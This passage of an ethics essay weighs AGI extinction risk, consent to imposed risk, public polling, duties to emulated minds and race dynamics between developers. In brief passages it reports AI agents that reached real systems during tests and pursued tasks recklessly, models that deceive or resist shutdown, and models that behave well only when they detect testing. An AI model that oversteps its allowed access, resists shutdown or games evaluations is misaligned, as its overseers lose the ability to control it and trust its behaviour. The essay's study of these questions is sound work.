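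Even so, More's principle does not clearly favour the launch. It takes the size of a harm into account, and a 5% chance of killing everyone is an enormous expected harm. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* (2005) favours expected values over the precautionary principle, but still finds a high degree of caution justified for new and transformative technologies. Strong precaution and the proactionary principle differ most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can show whether AGI is safe or dangerous, strong precaution blocks it and the proactionary principle allows it.

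### Why experts disagree about the danger

Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within ten years, although he judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger's estimate looks lower, but it covers a shorter period. If the danger were the same every year, his estimate would mean a yearly risk of more than 1%, compared with about 0.35% to 0.75% for Hinton's.

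Nobody has launched an AGI before, so neither figure can be based on a count of past launches. Both combine guesses about whether AGI will arrive in the period, how well safety research will go, and what people will do with the result. The laboratory's 5%, by contrast, is the chance that one particular launch will go wrong.

Sceptics think that even the low estimates are far too high. An essay in Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a treaty against superintelligence, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake us. It also argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible, because nearly all real processes reach a point where no further improvement is possible, and that AI systems will not develop their own goals, let alone decide to exterminate humanity. The essay concludes that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. Someone could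 use it to design a deadly virus, for example, but others could use it to design a vaccine.

Some of these claims are weaker than they seem. A system does not need a high score on any single scale to break into a computer network. Self-improvement probably has a limit, but that limit could be far above human ability. The vaccine example leaves out timing. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions of others.

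The claim about goals is harder to assess, and both sides can cite events from 2026. During cybersecurity tests, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the real systems of outside organisations. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

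None of these incidents involved a wish to harm humanity, and human error was partly to blame, as sceptics can point out. But an AI can be dangerous without a hostile goal if it will use harmful means to achieve an ordinary one. The incidents also weaken the argument that a model on a sealed computer is harmless, since the seal may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. They make it realistic, in Gardiner's sense, that an AI could escape from a test environment. Extinction would require a far more capable system that people could not stop, and the incidents are only weak evidence about that.

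Despite its scepticism, the Persuasion essay recommends that independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, which is close to strong precaution. People whose estimates of extinction risk differ a hundredfold can therefore still agree that a laboratory should not be the only judge of its own system.

### Klotz's evolutionary argument

Many warnings about extinction concern misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals that conflict with ours. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that alignment would not remove the danger, because it comes from general intelligence itself. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

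1. General intelligence has no long record of survival. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without it.
2. Cleverer animals did not do better in mass extinctions. Small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive the one that killed the dinosaurs.
3. General intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that leads a species to endanger itself, for example through nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because the power to change the world outruns the ability to foresee the results.
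4. An AGI would have the same power and the same blind spots, even if it were well aligned.
5. Therefore the value of general intelligence is uncertain, and people who want to build more of it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a whole group of related animals against a single species. Nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of those had no general intelligence. Klotz acknowledges that looking only at survivors biases the comparison. The mass extinctions are also a poor test, since no animal alive at the time had general intelligence. Klotz thinks the most compelling objection is that an intelligent species might prevent its own extinction, but he replies that none has yet shown that it can. Humans made a start in 2022, when NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft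 into it.

The claim about self-made dangers is much stronger. Humans have clearly created several new ways to cause their own extinction, most of them within the last century. Intelligent species may not be the only ones that endanger themselves, though. Cyanobacteria, another of Klotz's examples of endurance, filled the air with oxygen, and some geologists think this helped cause an ice age that covered most of the planet.

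Whether aligned AGI would inherit this problem depends on what causes it. Klotz thinks that every major capability brings a matching danger, and that nobody has explained how to separate the two. But nuclear weapons are dangerous largely because rival states own them. A single AGI that cared about human survival might choose not to build such weapons, or warn us against them, but many AGIs, each faithfully serving a different government, could make the rivalry worse. So alignment may well be insufficient because people have conflicting aims, but that does not show that intelligence is self-destructive by nature.

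The argument's weakest step is inferring what we should value from how long a species lasts. If a drug would turn our descendants into something like horseshoe crabs, safe for the next 400 million years but unable to think, hardly anyone would want humanity to take it. We want humanity to last mainly because of what people's lives contain, and much of that depends on intelligence.

Klotz acknowledges that facts about evolution cannot settle what is good, and says he is only attacking a factual assumption behind the case for AGI, that general intelligence is obviously valuable. But Bostrom and Jones argue that AGI could benefit individuals by curing diseases and making people richer, not that intelligence makes species last. Klotz himself distinguishes individual benefit from species survival when he cites one study in which birds with larger brains were less likely to die, and another in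 which mammals with larger brains were more likely to face extinction. The second study attributes the mammals' higher risk to long pregnancies and small litters, which do not apply to software.

His practical conclusion also requires a stronger precautionary principle than the one he cites. The formulation he calls the strongest is essentially the weak wording of the Rio Declaration, which does not shift the burden of proof to developers. He needs Sachs's version, which does, and the dangers people created in the last century support that version far better than the crabs do.

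Klotz also gives a reason for caution for the machines' sake. If AGIs could be conscious, their makers would be rather like parents, who should care whether a child can live well and not only whether it is useful. He suggests that giving such beings a kind of mind that endangers itself might wrong them. Their possible suffering is a serious reason for care. But members of a species with a short future can still have good lives, and parents do not wrong a child merely because humanity may not last another thousand years.

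## Consent to risks imposed on everyone

Consent seems to matter, yet a regulator could follow any precautionary rule without consulting the public. Almost nobody outside the 5% laboratory has agreed to its launch, unlike the healthy volunteer who has accepted the danger of a brain implant. The launch might therefore wrong people even if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Philosophers call exposing other people to a chance of harm "risk imposition", whether or not the harm occurs.

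Requiring consent to every imposed risk would be absurd, because each driver slightly endangers every pedestrian on the route, and one pedestrian who refused could stop all the traffic. But if consent were never required, a man could hold a half-loaded revolver to a sleeping stranger's head and pull the trigger, and he would have done nothing wrong as long as it didn't fire. A workable rule has to allow ordinary driving while forbidding acts like this one.

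### Risks people may impose without asking

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, but makes an exception for fair exchange. You may endanger me by driving if I may endanger you in the same way and the whole practice leaves each of us better off. Someone who lives beside a motorway and is too poor to own a car gets much of the danger and little of the benefit. On Hansson's view, society owes that person safer roads or something else in return.

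The 5% laboratory does badly on this test. It endangers everyone alive, and hardly anyone endangers its staff to a similar degree. It could try to make up for this by binding itself to share its cures with everyone at cost. It would still have to show that the arrangement was good for each person, including people who would rather keep an ordinary lifespan than gamble on a longer one.

Contractualists, following the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare objections one person at a time and don't add them up, so a million small inconveniences never outweigh a death. When an act imposes risks, the verdict can depend on whether they compare objections before the outcome is known (*ex ante*) or after (*ex post*). Suppose a new road saves each of a million people several hours a year and gives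 each a one-in-a-million chance of dying on it. *Ex ante*, everybody has reason to accept the road, because people routinely take risks of that size to save less time. *Ex post*, about one person has died, and that person's objection outweighs the objection of anyone who would lose a few hours a year without the road. Someone who always judged *ex post* would have to forbid most roads and flights.

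Judging *ex ante* can permit too much. A city might hold a lottery to pick one resident in a million for a fatal medical experiment that helps all the others. Before the draw, the plan improves each resident's prospects. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the *ex ante* view, answers that each stage of a plan must be acceptable on its own, and once the city has drawn a name, that person can object to certain death.

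The launch differs from the road and the lottery because everyone wins or loses together. A contractualist who compares people's prospects before the launch (*ex ante*) might even side with the laboratory. A 5% chance of death would take an average of three years from a twenty-year-old with sixty years left, but an eighty-year-old with heart failure would lose any hope of a cure if nobody launched. If the contractualist compares actual outcomes instead (*ex post*), someone dies and has a complaint whether or not the laboratory launches. A better contractualist objection is that people can reasonably reject a principle that lets any company risk everyone's life on its own estimate, because the next company might estimate the risk at 5% when it is really 50%.

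Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give if asked. A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would almost certainly agree, and the laboratory could likewise argue that rational people would accept the risk of the launch for the sake of its cures. But the doctor has to guess only because the patient can't answer, and most of the people the launch endangers could be asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a gamble is fair or sensible, that is a reason to take it, and imagining that people would agree adds no further reason.

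### How much risk is tolerable

Häggström, one of the critics of Bostrom's case for speed, had already written about imposed risk in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would, of course, decline. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, which was imminent when he wrote in August 2025. That release put eight billion lives at stake instead of four, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and OpenAI, unlike the driver, did not ask the people it put at risk.

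The comparison is weakest in how it treats benefits. A passenger who was bleeding to death might well tell the driver to jump, and supporters of AGI think that many of us are in that passenger's position. Häggström accepts that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but thinks the number of lives at stake increases even more.

No release is free of risk, so Häggström asks how small a chance of global catastrophe would be acceptable. He wouldn't object to 10⁻³⁰, since crossing a street is probably more likely to set one off. (A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.) A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 8,000 deaths on average. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might yet live on Earth, Bostrom's conservative estimate, raises the average to ten billion. Häggström takes these figures seriously but doesn't treat them as decisive,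 because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept far more. In 2023 he put his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction he would tolerate from continued AI development, at 2%. He reasoned that AI might also save humanity from other dangers. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own limit, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage.

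He also warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A total limit of 2% spread over 35 releases allows only about 0.06% each. This arithmetic assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can produce a system that seeks power, the total would be lower, and each safe release would be weak evidence that later ones are safe. Either way, the limit has to cover the whole programme, including competitors' releases.

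One precedent is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but in their report, dated a year after the test, they still called for more work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times higher than Compton's.

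### Ceilings for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous industries set much lower limits on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and most such accidents would kill nobody outside the plant. American and European aviation authorities want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. The laboratory's 5% risk from a single launch is 500 times that yearly limit.

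Limits on risk are usually stricter when one accident could kill many people. The British regulator considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed all 8.2 billion people alive would have to be rarer than once in 820 billion years. Nobody could show that any activity is that safe, and the regulator never meant the rule to cover extinction.

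A supporter of AGI can fairly say that these industries offer smaller benefits. Other sources could replace a reactor's electricity, but there might be no other way to find a cure for ageing. That could justify a higher risk ceiling for AGI, though the gap is enormous.

A more practical difficulty is measuring the risk. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have tested thousands of pumps. Häggström argues that tests of AI models can't yet support such estimates, because no set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might behave well only when it detects signs of testing. Testers also have to use a model before they know whether it is safe. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they have not done so.

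People who live near a reactor haven't individually agreed to it either. But the risk to them is low, a regulator can close the plant, and they can vote out the government. That is some way short of consent, but it is much more than anyone has with the 5% laboratory.

### Operating on everyone at once

In Bostrom's analogy with heart surgery, the patient decides for himself. A surgeon who operates after he refuses commits assault, however good the odds. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who had to operate on a whole town or on nobody. Some townspeople are dying and beg for the operation, but others feel well and refuse it. Even if Bostrom is right about everyone's life expectancy, the surgeon would still lack permission to operate on the town.

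Supporters of a launch can reply that refusing to launch also imposes a choice on everyone. The dying townspeople didn't agree to give up their cure for their neighbours' safety. If every healthy person has a veto, the healthy impose death on the sick without their consent. This is a serious argument, and anyone who thinks that letting people die is as bad as killing them should regard both choices as impositions.

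Ordinary morality distinguishes between refusing to save someone and imposing death on him. A man with kidney failure has no right to a stranger's kidney, even if he will die without it. He may try an untested drug himself, but he may not put it in the town's water supply. We don't say that the stranger or the town imposes death on him by refusing. The charge of imposing death has more force against governments, because a ban on AGI would stop someone who was willing to provide a cure. People have often had good reason to resent drug regulators for doing that. Still, a launch would also endanger people who did not want it, so its supporters would have to explain why the sick man's need outweighs his neighbours' refusal.

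Medicine's rule of informed consent does not extend easily to projects that impose risks on everyone. Häggström cites a dilemma from Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would make large projects impossible, and much of the technology that made people richer would never have existed. Without a veto, some people cannot opt out, so they have not given informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

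### Whether public approval could stand in for consent

Campaigners already appeal to public opinion. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, released a poll alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until conditions including "strong public buy-in" are met. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

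The institute had polled 2,000 American adults. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks or months. This last point could have alarmed some readers.

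Two polls from September 2026 used shorter questions. The AP-NORC Center asked about the pace of AI, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the Quinnipiac poll's sample size. The same month, the firm Public First asked a blunter question for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

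| Poll | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 (±2.2 points) | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable (30% never); 16% by normal business processes or as fast as possible |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 2,140 (±2.9 points) | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slowly |
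| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 (±3.5 points) | What should US companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| The Blaze, on Public First's poll | 2,064 | Pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |

Few Americans in these polls want companies to go faster, but the share who would stop development varies. Much of that variation probably comes from the wording, since people who can choose "slow down" often do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that very few wanted to stop AI completely. People also support policies that conflict. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters had to choose between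 options, usually presented with the strongest objection to each, and they preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

AP-NORC's question also doesn't show why people object to the pace. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) interviewed a truck driver who was mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. He and someone who fears extinction could both answer "too fast". The overall result is fairly stable, though. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option in February, which 16% chose, and 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly.

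Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is easy to agree with, because someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly be somewhat concerned. Its finding that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, is more informative because the question included a downside.

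Campaigners sometimes overstate these results. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% includes people who were unsure or were happy to leave development to normal business.

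Consent is supposed to be informed, but it isn't clear what a better-informed public would choose. The institute's poll included a quiz about what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the correct answers included that AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who already worried about AI had an advantage. Among respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% favoured unrestricted development, an unusually high share.

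A poll can't substitute for anyone's consent. Respondents give up nothing by answering, they know that their answers won't settle the matter, and even a large majority probably could not consent to risking everyone else's lives. Polls are more useful for testing a claim of hypothetical consent. A developer who says that sensible people would accept the gamble has to explain why so few Americans do when asked. Americans do see benefits, since 83% in the Future of Life Institute's poll called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

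Voters could also leave the decision to someone they trust, but they disagree on whom. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### People abroad and people not yet born

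About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so even a fair American referendum would leave the other 96% without a say. American nuclear testing left people without a say in the same way. After the hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States, which governed the islands under a UN agreement, went on testing there until 1958. An international treaty could give other countries a formal voice, although some of their governments do not answer to their own people.

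Future people can't vote or answer polls. Governments sometimes appoint a representative for them, and Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. Such a representative could object to a launch that might leave later generations living under a bad and permanent regime. Extinction is different because the people who would have been born never exist, so none of them can complain about having had no say. A theory that explains wrongs entirely by individual complaints therefore can't account for what many people find worst about extinction. People who think this have to say that extinction would be bad even though the unborn had no right to consent to it, which is roughly the impersonal view.

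### Implants for adults and children

Consent is much easier for cognitive enhancement, since a healthy adult can refuse an implant. But a patient who agrees to an operation may not be able to foresee what will happen to the company that makes the implant. Second Sight, an American maker of retinal implants, stopped supporting them around 2020, when more than 350 people had them. Volunteers for a memory implant would need to know who would repair it in twenty years, and the company might not be able to tell them.

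A young child can't consent to an implant. Parents consent to medical treatment for their children because the child needs it and waiting would do harm. A healthy child usually doesn't need enhancement and could decide for themselves at eighteen. Supporters can reply that young brains adapt more easily, so waiting might lose most of the benefit. Parents also routinely make lasting choices for their children without asking permission, such as teaching them to read.

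Unlike reading, an implant requires brain surgery, and a company could withdraw it or change how it works. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before children are old enough to make them. On this view, a safely removable implant would be easier to defend than a permanent one. Even a permanent implant could open more options than it closed if it improved learning. But parents would need strong evidence of that, and it would have to come from the first children to have the device.

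### Minds that do not exist yet

A developer of AGI may also have duties to the AGI. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if an AI's own interests matter morally, it is extremely hard to avoid both a dangerous AI and a mistreated one. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The best science of the time indicates that she is conscious, and she is at least as capable as an ordinary adult. The company wants to make sure she is aligned.

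The company often tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see what she would do. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They cause her stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, and they delete many copies of her. The company then sells her labour. Bradley and Saad find ten likely wrongs in this story: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting (deliberately limiting her abilities) and disenfranchisement.

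Each wrong is hard to remove because it is tied to a safety measure. The company can find out how Emma would behave when free only by freeing her, which endangers people, or by deceiving her into thinking she is free. Locking up an innocent person is wrong, but letting an untested Emma out would be reckless. Keeping backups instead of deleting failed copies would leave the company with more and more minds to look after.

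The company might try to design an Emma who agrees to all this. Bradley and Saad argue that her consent would not count for much. The process that makes her agree begins before she can agree to anything. She can't be properly informed while the tests depend on deceiving her. Her mind also keeps changing, so consent at one stage may not last until the next. And if engineers can make a mind consent to whatever they like, its consent is poor evidence that they are treating it well.

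Giving Emma great pleasure would not settle the matter either. If you punch a colleague, you wrong her even if you once got her a pay rise. Pleasure for one copy also does nothing for one the company has already deleted.

All of this could harm Emma only if she has interests of her own. Bradley and Saad argue that it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that a brain emulation has interests like ours below 1%. In their story, Emma and her copies go through about ten billion years of experience during the last stage of testing. One per cent of that is 100 million years, or more than a million human lifetimes. Not all of those years would be bad, but few people would accept a 1% chance of mistreatment on that scale without a very good reason.

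The 1% figure is much easier to defend for Emma than for the successors of today's chatbots, because her structure copies a human brain. Bradley and Saad extend the argument to those successors but claim only that some may deserve moral consideration. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body will put the chance lower. A mind unlike ours might not care about deletion or lost memories, in which case some of the ten wrongs would not apply to it, but it might also suffer in ways nobody has thought to check for.

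Bradley and Saad think ethical alignment may be possible, and they want developers to delay building such minds until they know how to align them without mistreating them. Delay would not wrong Emma, because someone who never exists cannot have a complaint about it. But they doubt that developers can avoid creating such minds for long, and once one exists, its makers will have to choose between testing it in these ways and trusting it.

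## Power and the argument that someone else will build it

Bradley and Saad ask developers to wait, but many developers believe that waiting would achieve nothing because somebody else would go ahead. They could answer most objections to AGI in the same way. Perhaps nobody outside the 5% laboratory has agreed to its launch, and perhaps its leaders are biased, but if a more reckless laboratory is about to launch anyway, stopping the careful one might make things worse. This race argument has three premises and a conclusion:

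1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. It is better that we build it than that a less careful rival does.
3. Our taking part does not raise the total risk.
4. Therefore we may take part, and perhaps we must.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, defends a mild version of this argument. Several rich organisations with doubtful aims are already pursuing AGI and will probably continue, so developers with better intentions should not hold back too much. Van Belle compares these developers to the American physicists who built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, says his former colleagues reason the same way. According to his resignation post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), they expect nobody else to act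 responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk."

### Who can say that it will happen anyway

The more power people or institutions have over the race to build AGI, the weaker their excuse that someone else will build it anyway. The claim is most plausible from an employee, because a company with thousands of applicants can replace almost any researcher. It is less plausible from a leading company, because only a few others could take its place and its withdrawal might slow or embarrass them. It is least plausible from the United States or China, because the two governments could end the race. Either could stop its own companies and offer to do so if the other did the same.

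Even if somebody else would build the same system, they might build it later. If the 5% laboratory's withdrawal delayed the launch by a year, and safety research cut the risk by a tenth in that time, the risk would fall to 4.5%, or 41 million fewer expected deaths. A supporter of speed would point to the 62 million people who die in an ordinary year. The laboratory's choice would make a difference whichever figure matters more.

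Developers can also make the prediction come true by believing it. If each races only because it expects the others to, they will all race, even if every one would rather stop.

If five companies each join the race to build AGI because they believe they are the most careful developer, at least four of them are mistaken. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, reports that each American company believes it must reach AGI before the others because only it would use AGI morally. He rejects this, arguing that no company or country is ready to build AI safely. A conflict of interest is also especially likely to distort a company's opinion of its own carefulness.

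Suppose, though, that one company really is more careful. Its launch would carry a 5% risk and its rival's 10%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 10%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 7.5%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds three percentage points to each risk, the average becomes 10.5%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out. In this example, it should join only if racing adds less than 2.5 points.

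### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition to build the first powerful AI could lead teams to take fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its system has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

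A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Take the case where µ is 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. That extra chance is worth having only if the system then works, so the gain is half a point multiplied by the safety level. The cost is an extra point of risk in the races that the team would have won anyway. With two teams, that is half of all races, so cutting safety never pays and both teams take full precautions. With five teams it is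 only a fifth of them, and cutting pays until safety has dropped to 0.4, where the gain and the cost are both 0.2 points. The general formula for the safety level is

s = µ / (e × n)

or 1 if the result is greater than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and some others, all with µ at 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
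|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Surprisingly, knowing how capable each team is can also add danger. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a team that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay in front. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A leader half a unit ahead of a bitter rival takes only half the possible precautions, while one a full unit ahead can take them all.

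Extra competitors can reduce the danger, however, if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

The model counts against the claim that taking part adds no risk. When no team knows anyone's capability, a third team that joins the first two raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are alike, but the example can be extended to a newcomer that always takes full precautions. This newcomer still raises the risk to about 18%, because the other two teams respond to the extra competition by cutting their own safety. If the careful team instead joins four ordinary ones, the risk stays at about 50%, whereas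 an ordinary fifth team would have raised it to 60%. In that case, the team's precautions offset the harm done by joining but don't reduce the overall risk.

A company could reply that it is not an average entrant. If it can take full precautions and still win with a comfortable lead, joining the race may well make the world safer. This is the strongest argument for joining, and it requires the company to use its lead for safety.

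The model also includes only one race with one prize, and nobody can negotiate or learn from a smaller accident. Its result about information applies to knowing who is ahead, not to knowing whether a rival is keeping its safety promises. A treaty would need inspections to check those promises, and Armstrong and his co-authors warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) presents a later model in which developers copy successful strategies. If a developer can win the race quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves everyone else worse off. If the race is long, some conditions favour safe behaviour without regulation, while under others society would gain from more risk-taking. A rule that suits one kind of race could therefore do harm in another.

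Both models assume that precautions slow a developer down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. If customers want obedient models, competition could encourage some safety work. But it would not encourage a company to spend an extra six months looking for a rare and disastrous fault that its customers will never notice.

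Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was worried about what it would do under greater pressure.

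### Glover on making no difference

An employee is too small a player for this kind of model, and can say that the company will do the same work without them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Glover observes that this excuse would cover almost any wrong, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he finds it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

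Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed nobody, although the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's share of the total harm, which is one lunch. Kagan (2011) discusses the same kind of case, in which many acts together do harm but no single act seems to matter.

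Counting shares makes a large difference for AI workers. If 5,000 employees contribute equally to the 5% laboratory's launch, each one's share of the 410 million expected deaths is 82,000, which few people would call negligible.

The beans example doesn't settle the chemist's case, however, because a replacement would do the same share of the harm. Glover looks instead at the side effects of taking or refusing the job. If the chemist refuses, he could do useful research that his replacement might not have done. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may come to think better of such work, and if he refuses on principle, he can criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job in order to work slowly would require constant deception, which could spread to the rest of his life. Refusals may also create what Glover calls a spiral, in which each one makes the next more likely.

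These effects don't always settle the matter. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work, whose refusal nobody would notice. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Glover is also unimpressed by refusals meant only to keep one's own hands clean. He discusses a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that the lie may come into the world but not through me, and objects that other people may suffer for this purity. We can admire someone's integrity and still think they made the wrong choice.

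Many people will find this too lenient. A guard who joins a death camp because someone else would fill the post anyway seems to do something terrible, even if the number of victims stays the same. On that view, a person's own actions matter as well as the outcome. The race argument would then fail for anyone who believes that launching AGI violates people's rights, however careless the rival is.

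Glover also considers the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting the twentieth, whom soldiers would otherwise kill along with the rest. Glover thinks the traveller should shoot. A company that builds AGI to stop someone worse from doing so sees itself in a similar position. But the traveller knows what the soldiers will do and how many people he will save, whereas the company is guessing about its rival, its own carefulness and how the rival will respond.

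### Rotblat's departure

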